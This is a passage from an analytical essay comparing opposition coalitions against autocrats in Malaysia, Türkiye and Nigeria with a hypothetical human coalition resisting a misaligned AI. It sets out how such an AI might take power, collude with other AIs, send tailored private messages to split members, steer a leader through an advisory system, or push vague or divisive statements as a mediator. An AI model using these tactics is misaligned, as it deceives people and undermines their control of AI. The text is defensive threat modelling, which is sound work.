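Thompson's model depends on the AI wanting what people make. If the AI could run the mines with its own machines after taking them, its later income *L* would fall less. If *L* rose from 20 to 30 in the example, the AI would hold back only if it valued next year's gain at at least 86% of today's. If *L* reached 40, as much as the AI got by sharing, no amount of patience would make it hold back.

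Thompson argues that a superintelligence would have more valuable things to do than mine zinc, so it would leave such work to people. But people take up land and electricity that the AI could use for something else. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1. If the cost fell that far, feeding and housing a miner might cost more than the miner's work was worth to the AI.

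The same change would weaken human defectors. A walkout can hurt an AI that needs thousands of people to run power stations, make chips and repair its computers. Once the AI needs only a few hundred, it can pay them better, watch them more closely and replace those who leave. Each would also expect a walkout to fail, and so would be less likely to join one. In the officer's calculation, the ruler would be less likely to fall, so the officer would stay loyal without liking the ruler any better.

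Other AIs would also become harder to win over. Suppose ten AIs plan to take power and divide gains worth 100 equally. If the plan has a 50% chance of success and failure is worth nothing, each expects to gain 5. If people offer 6 to any informer, and an AI is 90% sure they will honour the offer, it expects to gain 5.4 by informing, which should tempt at least one of the ten. If the plan's chance of success rises to 80%, each expects to gain 8 from it, and people would have to offer almost 9.

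Defections help people most while AI systems still depend on humans. But the evidence against an AI is also likely to be weakest then, and an engineer may have only a few odd records and a suspicion. California's law helps in that situation by protecting reports based on "reasonable cause to believe". However, its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is too demanding, because the engineer would have to estimate how much harm an AI might do before anyone knew its goals.

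## Who could lead the coalition, and what would hold it together?

Both the people who leave a ruler's side and the ruler's old opponents want to know who will be in charge afterwards. In South Korea in the late 1980s, the military regime's candidate for president won with 36% of the vote. The two main opposition candidates had 54% between them, but neither would step aside for the other. *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* (Gandhi and Ong, 2019) gives this as an example of what happens when a regime's opponents cannot agree on one candidate.

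A compromise leader reassures each member that victory will not hand power to its rival. The leader does not have to be neutral or even well liked; it matters more which members need reassuring.

### The members who could leave

Gandhi and Ong place the ruler and two opposition parties, A and D, on a line by policy. Suppose the ruler is at 0, A at 2 and D at 8. If D leads the coalition, its policies are 6 steps from those A's supporters want, while the ruler's are 2 steps away. A's supporters will back the coalition only if a change of government, together with any ministries A receives, is worth more to them than the 4 extra steps. If A leads, D's supporters are 6 steps from the coalition's policies but 8 from the ruler's, so they will back it even if they place no value on a change of government. The coalition therefore has a reason to let A lead, even if D is larger.

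Gandhi and Ong tested this in Malaysia in August and September 2017, several months before a general election. The same coalition had governed the country since independence in 1957, and four opposition parties had united against it. A was Bersatu, a new party that defended the legal privileges of ethnic Malays and other indigenous groups. D was the Democratic Action Party (DAP), a secular left-wing party that opposed those privileges and drew most of its support from Chinese and Indian voters.

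Interviewers telephoned 1,277 supporters of the four parties and told them that the government would certainly win if the parties ran separately. Over 90% then said they were likely to vote for the coalition. Later in the call, the interviewers told everyone that the coalition might win if it stayed together. They also told about a third of the sample, chosen at random, that the DAP would be the coalition's largest party and supply the prime minister, and told another third that Bersatu would. Then they asked everyone again how likely they were to vote for the coalition.

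Among Bersatu supporters who heard that the DAP would lead, support for the coalition fell by 32 percentage points. DAP supporters who heard that Bersatu would lead did not change their minds. Supporters of Amanah, another new and untested party in the coalition, hardly reacted to the prospect of a DAP government, so fear of a bigger partner doesn't explain the difference. Gandhi and Ong cannot rule out ethnic prejudice as part of the explanation.

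The main result rests on only about a hundred Bersatu supporters, and fewer than 6% of the people approached took part. But a fall of 32 points is large, and two extra sentences were enough to produce it. Over 95% of the opposition supporters surveyed had said it was important for the governing party to change from time to time.

### Malaysia from 2018 to 2020

In January 2018 the coalition chose Mahathir Mohamad, the founder of Bersatu, as its candidate for prime minister. He was 92 and had held the post for 22 years as head of UMNO, the party the coalition wanted to remove from power. The coalition's best-known figure, Anwar Ibrahim, was in prison and could not stand. He had once been Mahathir's deputy, but after they fell out, Mahathir accused him of sodomy and called him "morally unfit" to be prime minister, as Malaysiakini recalled.

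All four party leaders signed an agreement that Mahathir would govern first and give way to Anwar once the new government had obtained a royal pardon for him (Malay Mail, 2018). Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah, would be deputy prime minister. The parties also agreed which party would contest each seat in peninsular Malaysia. *PH's Unprecedented Demonstration of Opposition Unity* (Saat, 2018) lists 52 seats for Bersatu and only 35 for the DAP, although the DAP had been the largest opposition party at the previous election.

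The coalition won 113 of the 222 seats in May, one more than it needed. Gandhi and Ong estimate that it would have lost 5 to 12 of these seats if 30% of Bersatu's voters had deserted. They credit the announcement of a Malay prime minister and deputy with preventing this, though their survey did not test Mahathir's name. A corruption scandal around the sitting prime minister also helped. Polls cited in *Four arenas* (Ostwald and Oliver, 2020) put the coalition's share of the Malay vote at only 25 to 30%, so Mahathir reassured enough Malay voters, but well short of a majority.

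The agreement tied the handover to a pardon but set no date. When Mahathir accepted the nomination, he said "the party" would decide when Anwar took over. A week after the election he spoke of staying for "one or two years", according to the South China Morning Post's *Mahathir and Anwar*. Bersatu did not trust Anwar to defend Malay interests, and by 2019 it was exploring a government without him, according to *Why Did BERSATU Leave Pakatan Harapan?* (2020), from the Singapore research institute ISEAS.

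On 21 February 2020 the coalition's leaders met to discuss the handover. Three days later Mahathir resigned and Bersatu left the coalition, which lost its majority. Bersatu then joined UMNO in a new government, although Mahathir had opposed leaving the coalition.

The promise to Anwar held while the parties needed each other to win. After they won, Bersatu had other possible partners, and its voters had other parties to vote for. With a fixed handover date, everyone could have seen whether Mahathir was keeping his word, but Bersatu could still have left when the date came.

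### Türkiye in 2023

The Turkish coalition that failed to unseat Erdoğan in 2023 had a much more detailed agreement and a worse quarrel about its leader. Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the head of its largest member, the Republican People's Party, wanted to run for president. Meral Akşener, who led the second-largest, the nationalist Good Party, thought he would lose and preferred the mayor of Istanbul, Ekrem İmamoğlu, or the mayor of Ankara, Mansur Yavaş. Both mayors belonged to Kılıçdaroğlu's party and would not challenge him.

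On 3 March, ten weeks before the election, Akşener walked out. She returned three days later, after the others agreed that both mayors would become vice-presidents. The five other party leaders would also be vice-presidents, according to Duvar English's *Turkey's main opposition alliance announces CHP leader Kılıçdaroğlu as joint presidential candidate*. Every party would have at least one ministry, and the president would need the leaders' consent for national security policy, senior appointments and a state of emergency. Kılıçdaroğlu lost the second round by 47.8% to 52.2%.

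It is unclear whether anyone else would have won. Shortly before the vote, Baruh and Çarkoğlu (2024), in *Difficult choices*, asked 995 people to rate how much they liked each of the three men from 0 to 10. Yavaş averaged 5.1, Kılıçdaroğlu 4.9 and İmamoğlu 4.6. But how much people liked Kılıçdaroğlu depended almost entirely on how much they trusted his own party's voters, while Yavaş also appealed to people who trusted Good Party voters. Kılıçdaroğlu had the advantage among people who trusted voters of the main pro-Kurdish party, whose support the coalition also needed. İmamoğlu was a risky choice because a court had sentenced him to prison a few months earlier and he faced a political ban.

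The dispute itself probably did some harm. In *The Unlikely Survival of Erdoğan in Turkey's May 2023 Elections*, Çarkoğlu argues that it severely damaged cooperation within the alliance and drew as much attention as the economic crisis. But Erdoğan also had other advantages. In one month, the state broadcaster gave 32 hours of coverage to his speeches and 32 minutes to Kılıçdaroğlu's rallies.

Yavuzyilmaz and Esen (2024) attribute the coalition's weakness partly to the unequal size of its members and partly to party leaders' control over nominations. Malaysia's coalition avoided this problem because its largest party did not insist on leading. But a candidate acceptable to several parties may still win too few votes. In 2014 two Turkish opposition parties agreed on Ekmeleddin İhsanoğlu, a conservative, who won 38.4% of the vote, according to SWP (2022), a German research institute.

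### Who could play this part against an AI?

No coalition of states and companies has yet had to choose a leader against a misaligned AI, so we can only infer how that choice would go from the experience of opposition coalitions. By Gandhi and Ong's reasoning, the member to worry about is the one that would do best outside the coalition, which is probably the company or state with the most advanced AI. That member and its rivals would each suspect a leader from the other camp of using a pause to their own advantage, either to catch up or to stay ahead.

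A neutral body, such as an international agency that builds no AI, would have no lead in AI to protect, but it would have as much trouble as the evaluators in finding experts with no ties to the companies. Neutrality might also be the wrong criterion. Mahathir was acceptable because he came from the part of the coalition that was most likely to lose its supporters. A coalition against an AI might do better with a head from the front-runner's side and a deputy from its main rival's. The deputy would have real powers, and the two would swap roles on a published date.

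Someone respected in several camps could also lead the coalition, such as a former AI company head who, like Magyar, had broken with their old side. Such a person may be hard to find. A good reputation among American engineers might help little in Beijing, or even hurt, much as Kılıçdaroğlu's appeal to one group of voters did not extend to another.

The members could also do without a leader. They would agree on rules, such as a published limit on what AI systems may do, and each would act on its own when a system broke one. Nobody would have to trust a rival with power. This could work well for events the members had foreseen, but they would still need someone to negotiate with a wavering government or decide what to do about an incident nobody had imagined.

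### A promise harder to keep than cabinet seats

Whoever leads the coalition, its members have to believe that none of them will use the pause or the victory to get ahead in AI. In Türkiye, a party would have known at once if it didn't get the ministry it was promised, but a company might secretly keep training a model for months before anyone noticed.

Let *g* be what a member gains by breaking its promise undetected, *L* what it loses if the others catch it, and *d* the chance that they do. Keeping the promise pays when

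*dL* > (1 − *d*)*g*, or equivalently *d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*).

Suppose a party could gain 10 by taking a partner's ministry, but would end up 30 worse off if its partners caught it and brought down the government. It keeps its word if the chance of being caught is above 25%, and the chance of being caught taking a ministry is close to 100%. If the prize were instead a secret lead in AI worth 90, with the same penalty, the chance would have to be above 75%. The lead might also make the cheat strong enough to ignore most of the punishment. If that reduced the penalty to 10, the chance would have to be above 90%. Shared monitoring would make detection more likely, but it is doubtful that inspectors could reach that level.

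A member might also pull ahead without cheating. It could obey a ban on training while building data centres and hiring its rivals' researchers, then start from a better position when the ban ended. If the coalition won, somebody would also hold the files of the AI it had stopped. Engineers who learned a new method from those files could not give that knowledge back the way a party can give back a ministry.

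States have failed to solve a similar problem before. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side's plan would have left the other exposed for a time, and the talks failed.

Small simultaneous steps reduce that exposure. If the members put their chips under joint control a tenth at a time, a member that cheated on one step might gain 9 instead of 90. With a penalty of 30, a 23% chance of catching it would be enough to deter it. The members could also agree to share any discovery made during the pause, and to lock away the stopped system so that no member could open it without the others. All of these measures would take time.

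### One leader or several?

A single leader can act quickly. Kılıçdaroğlu, as president, would have needed his partners' consent to declare a state of emergency, and an AI could do a lot of damage in the time seven or eight people take to consult each other. A single leader can also bargain for everyone and tell the public what to do.

But a coalition that depends on one person can lose that person, as the Inca empire did when Pizarro captured its ruler. İmamoğlu has been in prison since March 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court resumes İmamoğlu trial after 40-day recess*. In September 2026 his old rival for the nomination became open to his candidacy, according to Euronews' *CHP's Kılıçdaroğlu opens door to İmamoğlu's Turkish presidential bid* (2026). Two months later a court banned İmamoğlu from politics over alleged vote-rigging at a party congress, but acquitted a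 mayor who had since joined Erdoğan's party, according to Bianet's *CHP 38. Kurultay Davası* (2026). Somer and McCoy's *7 Lessons from Turkey's Effort to Beat a Populist Autocrat* (2023) described the long list of vice-presidents as an obstacle to this tactic, since Erdoğan could not easily sideline all of them.

An AI might discredit or impersonate a leader, though it could not order a court to ban one. In 2023 Erdoğan showed a rally a fabricated video in which a founder of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, endorsed Kılıçdaroğlu. Çarkoğlu's analysis of post-election survey data suggests that such misinformation won Erdoğan few votes, perhaps because most voters had already taken sides. A forged message from a leader to the other members could be more dangerous than a public video, since it would have to deceive only a few people for a few hours.

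The leader might also be genuine and sincere but badly advised. Someone who has to follow events in thirty countries will probably use an AI system to summarise reports and suggest priorities. If that system were misaligned, or took its information from one that was, it could steer the coalition without forging anything. The leader's colleagues would see a trusted person making slightly poor decisions.

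Dividing the leader's powers would help with several of these dangers. Suppose six people hold authority, any two of them can order a pause, and five must agree to end it. If an AI has a 10% chance of controlling each person, and these chances are independent, it has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of controlling the five it would need to prevent or end a pause. It would have an 11% chance of controlling at least two, enough to cause needless pauses that might wear out people's patience. As with evaluators who share a tool, most of the protection would disappear if all six relied on the same AI adviser.

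People also have reason to fear the coalition's own institutions. A body that can enter any data centre and switch off any system could ruin a company or blackmail a government. Choi and Shen-Bayh's findings about African oppositions that won and then kept their predecessors' powers apply here too. The danger is greatest if the body is allowed to run advanced AI that it forbids to everyone else, because it would then have the lead that its members had promised not to take.

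The opposite risk is a body so restricted that it cannot stop anything. A reasonable compromise would be to let it halt systems but never operate them, and to end its powers on a fixed date unless the members renewed them. The Turkish coalition similarly planned for its president to use the office to replace the presidential system with a parliamentary one, and then to give up any party membership. Kılıçdaroğlu lost, so nobody knows whether he would have done it. An AI could wait for the powers to expire, so members would need to make renewal easy while the danger lasted.

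### What could an AI pre-empt?

In Malaysia, the government campaigned on the fear that the DAP would take over, and the coalition responded by naming its candidate for prime minister four months before the vote. An AI could exploit a similar fear in a coalition that has not chosen a leader, by telling each member that the one it trusts least will be in charge. Naming a leader early prevents this but gives the AI more time to target that person. A coalition that also names two or three successors from different camps loses less if its first choice is discredited.

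An AI could undermine the promise about the lead more easily than the choice of a leader. Rival developers already half expect each other to cheat, so a rumour of a secret training run would be believable, and it might be true. Without deceiving anybody, an AI could also offer one member a research breakthrough, which would give that member more to gain by breaking its word.

Joint locks on chips and a written line of succession are harder to undo once in place. But the members would have to set them up while AI systems still seemed controllable, when the front-runner has the least reason to agree.

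## Can a coalition prepare for attempts to split it?

A coalition that has agreed on a leader can still fall apart if its members quarrel. A ruler who tries to split a coalition usually exploits disagreements its members already have, so they can often guess which ones the ruler will use and agree beforehand how to respond.

### What Malaysia's parties agreed in advance

For decades, religion was the obvious way to split Malaysia's opposition, which included both the DAP, a secular party, and PAS, which wanted an Islamic state. Before the 1990 election, both were working with Semangat 46, a new party led by a former minister who had broken with the government. In Penang, a member of the ruling coalition claimed that the DAP must therefore support an Islamic state too, and pointed to election posters as proof.

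Ong describes how the parties limited the damage, although the ruling coalition still won. They formed two coalitions instead of one, with Semangat 46 in both, so the DAP and PAS never had to campaign together. PAS dropped the Islamic state from its manifesto and gave its supporters a booklet arguing that Islamic law allowed such alliances. The DAP's newsletter printed readers' letters both for and against cooperation.

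In 1999 the DAP and PAS campaigned together on a joint manifesto about democratic reform that played down the concerns of ethnic minorities. The DAP lost many of its supporters, and two of its best-known leaders lost their races. A manifesto that avoids a divisive subject can keep a coalition's leaders together, but opponents can still use that subject to divide its voters.

The parties were more successful at agreeing on candidates. They used a rule of thumb described by 12 of the 15 opposition leaders Ong interviewed. The DAP would stand where Malays made up less than about 45% of voters, PAS where they made up more than about 60%, and a multi-ethnic party in between. The rule worked because the figures were public and no party could inflate them.

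In 2016, two opposition parties in the state of Sarawak both wanted to contest six newly created districts, where neither had a record. They commissioned a respected polling firm, which found that one of them, the DAP, was more popular in five of the six. The other party objected that the poll had asked about parties, not candidates. Neither gave way, and all six districts had at least three candidates. The parties had agreed on who would measure their popularity but not on what the result would decide. AI companies could make the same mistake if they chose an evaluator before agreeing on which findings would oblige them to act.

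By 2018 the coalition had a written agreement on how to make joint decisions and settle disputes. The agreement allowed only one coalition candidate per district, from the party most likely to win there.

### Why Singapore's parties did less

Ong argues that party leaders make concessions like these only if they believe that the ruler is vulnerable and that they cannot win without each other. One setback for the ruler seldom changes many minds, but several in quick succession can. Between 1987 and 1989, Malaysia's ruling party went through a bitter leadership contest, a court declared it illegal, senior figures left, and Prime Minister Mahathir had a heart attack.

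In 1987, two South Korean candidates split the opposition vote. Both saw that the military regime was clearly weakening, but they had nearly equal support, from different regions, and each thought he could win alone.

Singapore's opposition parties learned to divide districts among themselves because avoiding a split vote helped each of them locally, but the ruling party never looked weak enough for them to run a joint national campaign. In an earlier dissertation, Ong had instead argued that Singapore's opposition parties were so similar that their supporters needed little persuading to vote for one another's candidates, whereas Malaysia's differed so much that they had to campaign jointly to win over each other's voters.

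Comparing two countries cannot settle which explanation is better, but Malaysia's history fits the later one better. The DAP and PAS were far apart throughout, yet the opposition campaigned jointly in 1990, 1999 and 2013 but not in 1986, 1995, 2004 or 2008. Ong finds that each joint campaign followed a run of setbacks for the government. Opposition leaders can also misjudge how weak a ruler is. In 2008 they thought the government was too dominant to justify a joint campaign, but it did unexpectedly badly.

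Both beliefs would matter in a coalition against an AI, although this is an inference. Members without the first would share the defeatism that Park and Tegmark describe, and members without the second would behave like the two South Korean candidates. Ong's argument also suggests that bitter rivals can be the most useful partners, because each brings something the other lacks. For example, an American and a Chinese company that agree on very little may add more to a coalition than two American companies that agree on everything.

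### Can rivals keep a bargain?

Tuncel Gurlek (2024), in *Pre-Electoral Opposition Coalitions in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes*, found that highly polarised opposition parties can agree, but only if each has a strong internal structure. The statistical part of the work, described in *Pre-Electoral Coalitions in Electoral Autocracies*, covers elections under such regimes from 1970 to 2019. Among parties with few internal divisions, greater distance between them made a coalition more likely.

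A party leader who signs a deal has to persuade others in the party to keep it. Ong recounts that in Egypt's 2005 legislative elections, many local candidates ignored their national leaders' instructions to withdraw in favour of coalition partners. Discipline helps a party keep its promises to rivals and leaves an outsider fewer people to turn against the deal.

Tuncel Gurlek's evidence concerns whether coalitions form, not whether they survive an attack or win. The Turkish coalition of 2023, one of the study's successes, nearly broke up over its candidate and then lost. Discipline also has a drawback when the opponent is good at persuasion. Members who follow their leader into a coalition may also follow that leader out of it, so an AI would need to influence fewer people.

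A pact between AI companies or governments would also depend on engineers, investors and legislatures. Before signing, members could ask each other who in their organisations would have to carry out the agreement and whether those people had accepted it.

### Nigeria in 2026

Nigeria's opposition has tried to unite for the presidential election of 16 January 2027. President Bola Tinubu won in 2023 with only 37% of the vote, while Atiku Abubakar received 29% and Peter Obi 25%. Tinubu's party, the All Progressives Congress (APC), knows that a united opposition can win, because it began as a merger of opposition parties and defeated a sitting president in 2015.

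Opposition leaders met in Ibadan in April 2026, but the effort lost momentum and the main figures went to separate parties, according to Ndujihe and Ajayi (2026, *Nigeria*). Orji (2026, *Opposition parties meet Atiku, Obi, Makinde over single candidate*) reported that in October the leaders of six parties held direct talks with five presidential candidates.

The organisers drew up a framework for a summit on 30 November. Oboh (2026), in *2027*, describes the framework as a pyramid. At the lowest level, parties commit to keep talking, and at the next, they promise not to attack one another. They settle disagreements "privately and respectfully", and each party decides how much further to go, since the upper levels are "earned through trust". Oboh reported the day after the summit that seven parties had signed its final statement. They planned joint rallies, a steering committee, and a joint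 committee to watch polling stations and record irregularities. But Eboesomi (2026), in *2027*, reports that the summit ended without a common candidate.

The parties had started with the promises that required the least sacrifice. That makes sense when there is plenty of time to build trust, but they had less than seven weeks. Some considered running separately and uniting for a second round, but there might not be one. In Nigeria, a candidate wins outright with the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states, which is how Tinubu won with 37%. As in South Korea, the two leading challengers were close enough in strength for each to think the other should withdraw.

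Meanwhile, Tinubu was winning over opponents. Ten sitting governors had joined the APC and none had left, which raised the number of states it controlled from 21 after the previous elections to 31 of 36 by November (Suleiman, *Nigeria*, allAfrica, 2026). Tinubu's campaign council also gave posts to politicians from outside the party (Rapheal, *After governors' pushback, APC embraces rainbow coalition*, 2026). One was a senator from the Peoples Democratic Party, which later signed the opposition's statement. This put the party on both sides, the kind of internal division that Tuncel Gurlek's findings suggest is a danger.

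Disunity also gave people a reason to defect. In July a group of opposition politicians and activists endorsed Tinubu, citing the opposition's failure to agree on one candidate (Dada, *2027*, 2026). They may have had other motives, but they could not have given this reason if the opposition had united.

Co-optation also caused trouble on Tinubu's side. Some of the new allies wanted to back him for president while running their own candidates for governor and parliament. Most APC-controlled states rejected this, and Tinubu urged people to vote for the APC at every level, according to Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026). An AI that made generous promises to several rivals could also cause resentment among them, but only if they found out about each other's offers.

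### Rivalries an AI would find ready-made

An AI that wanted to keep people divided could use the distrust that already exists between them. The largest rivalry is between the United States and China. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended the technique as standard. Each side can sincerely believe it is right, because distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but leading American developers forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

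AI companies also compete with each other. ABC News reported that calls for a coordinated slowdown divided the industry in mid-September, as worries about AI escaping human control grew. Any company that slowed down had to worry about the others overtaking it.

A third division is between people who worry mainly about present harms, such as discrimination and exploited workers, and those who worry mainly about losing control of future systems. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it distracted from harm AI companies were already causing. The public may be less divided than the experts. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks raised participants'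 concern about those risks without lowering their concern about present ones.

People also disagree about whether to hand important decisions to AI at all. That dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described some people at Anthropic as believing that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

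Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI*.

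All of these executives publicly opposed giving up human control, so much of the quarrel was about who was sincere. It also raised a real question about human control, since a society can keep its elections and still let AI do most of the work on which decisions depend. The companies still discussed the same remedy. Amodei said in the same exchange that AI improving itself might need limits, and OpenAI proposed limits on capability within days.

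### Joint statements across these lines

Rivals have already signed some joint statements. In July 2025 Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, met in Shanghai and called for international cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and employees of rival AI companies, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

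The broadest group signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The more than 100,000 signatories included Hinton, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement was one sentence long and included no reasons, so people could sign it because they feared extinction, unemployment or the power of technology companies. As in the No campaign in Chile, they only had to agree on the answer.

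The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, no government imposed the ban, and developers went on to train stronger models. In 2026, leading companies did agree to the joint letter on pacing and the White House Accords, but these committed them to much less.

Such statements help create common knowledge. A conservative who worries about AI can see that some liberals do too, which makes it harder to present the concern as the other side's cause. But signing is easy, and none of these texts assigned anyone a task or provided a way to settle disputes, so the signatories were still near the bottom of the Nigerian pyramid.

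### Does it help to warn people?

Coalition members could also learn to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Psychologists call this inoculation. People see a weakened example of a misleading argument and learn how it works, so that they can resist the real thing later. Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation, which means a typical inoculated person resisted persuasion better than about two-thirds of unprepared people.

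Effects are smaller outside the laboratory. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about tricks such as scapegoating and false choices. Within a day, viewers were about five percentage points better at recognising the trick in a sample headline.

The protection also fades. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, had people play a game in which they practised spreading fake news. Players who took regular tests afterwards were still better at spotting it three months later. Among players who were not tested in between, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. The tests seem to have worked as practice, so a coalition would probably do better with regular exercises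 than with one briefing.

Knowing that a message comes from an AI may not help people much in resisting it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans a policy argument written by an AI. It moved their views by nearly ten points on average, whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. This matters because chatbots can change opinions using ordinary arguments, without any recognisable trick, as the persuasion experiments described earlier found.

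None of these studies tested the situation a coalition would face. Participants judged headlines or arguments from strangers, whereas an attempt to split a coalition might use an accurate document about a partner's past behaviour. Training could teach members to check such a document with the partner before acting on it, but these studies don't show whether people would do so under pressure.

### An AI that helps people agree

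AI systems can also help groups find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it.

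Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, so the comparison does not show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the revised statements took account of minority objections as well as the majority's view.

A coalition of rivals might find such a system very useful, since it could read the positions of thirty governments overnight and suggest wording that all of them could accept. But it could also use its predictions of how members will react to divide them. Suppose four members would rate one statement 7, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10, and another 10, 10, 1 and 1. A mediator should propose the first, but a system trying to divide the group would propose the second and might defend it as bold and popular with half of the members.

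A misaligned mediator might do more damage by helping coalition members agree than by dividing them. If the statement with the widest support were also the vaguest, the mediator could recommend it every time, and the members would be satisfied with an ineffective plan. They would find this hard to detect, because vague compromises are common in honest negotiations too.

Members could reduce the risk by reading each other's original positions and comparing drafts from systems built by different developers. They could also refuse to let the mediator decide what counts as a sufficient response. These steps would take longer, and systems from different developers might share the same flaws. As with the messages in Cason and Mui's experiments, the system would also learn which member was closest to leaving.

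### Public wedges and private ones

An autocrat's attempts to split a coalition are mostly visible. Everyone can see who has joined the cabinet and whom the courts have banned, and the coalition can give one public answer. Even a rumour has to reach many people to change an election. An AI could instead send each member a different private message and adjust it to the reply. It could also tell each member a different story about the same partner, so that nobody else could correct it.

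A coalition of ten members has 45 pairs. If an AI tried to start a quarrel in each pair and had only a 5% chance of success each time, the chance of at least one quarrel would be about 90% (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). One quarrel need not end a coalition, particularly if the others can go on without the two members involved. But it might if every decision needed all ten to agree.

Sending many messages also makes the AI more likely to be discovered. If each of the ten members received one suspicious message and had a 30% chance of reporting it to the others, the chance that nobody reported anything would be under 3% (0.7¹⁰). Members who compared their messages could see the contradictions between them. A coalition therefore has good reason to adopt a standing rule that members share any damaging claim about a partner, and to let the leaders speak in person or through a channel that does not depend on the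 AI. The rule would work less well against messages that nobody recognised as suspicious.

But people who always expect attempts to divide them may start to see such attempts in ordinary disagreements. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more sceptical of all headlines, including true ones. Coalition members who reacted this way would distrust critics within their own ranks.

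Suppose an AI causes one in ten of a coalition's disputes, and members recognise 80% of those but also suspect manipulation in 20% of honest disputes. Out of 100 disputes, they will suspect 8 planted ones and 18 honest ones, so about 70% of their suspicions will be mistaken. If a member then warned that a shutdown plan would endanger hospital patients, colleagues might ask who gave them the idea instead of dealing with the risk. An AI would benefit from this mistrust even if it had never sent a message, and members could make the same accusation in bad faith to silence an opponent.

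Members can avoid much of this by responding to a claim in the same way whatever its source. If someone alleges that a partner is secretly training a model, inspectors can visit the partner's data centre whether the allegation came from an honest engineer or from an AI. The inspection can expose a real violation or let a falsely accused partner clear itself. The rule works poorly for claims that nobody can check, such as an allegation that a partner plans to betray the others later. For those, members could agree that nobody will leave or retaliate until a waiting period has passed and the leaders of the two members involved have met. This would also delay a member who had good reason to leave, and the AI could use the extra time.
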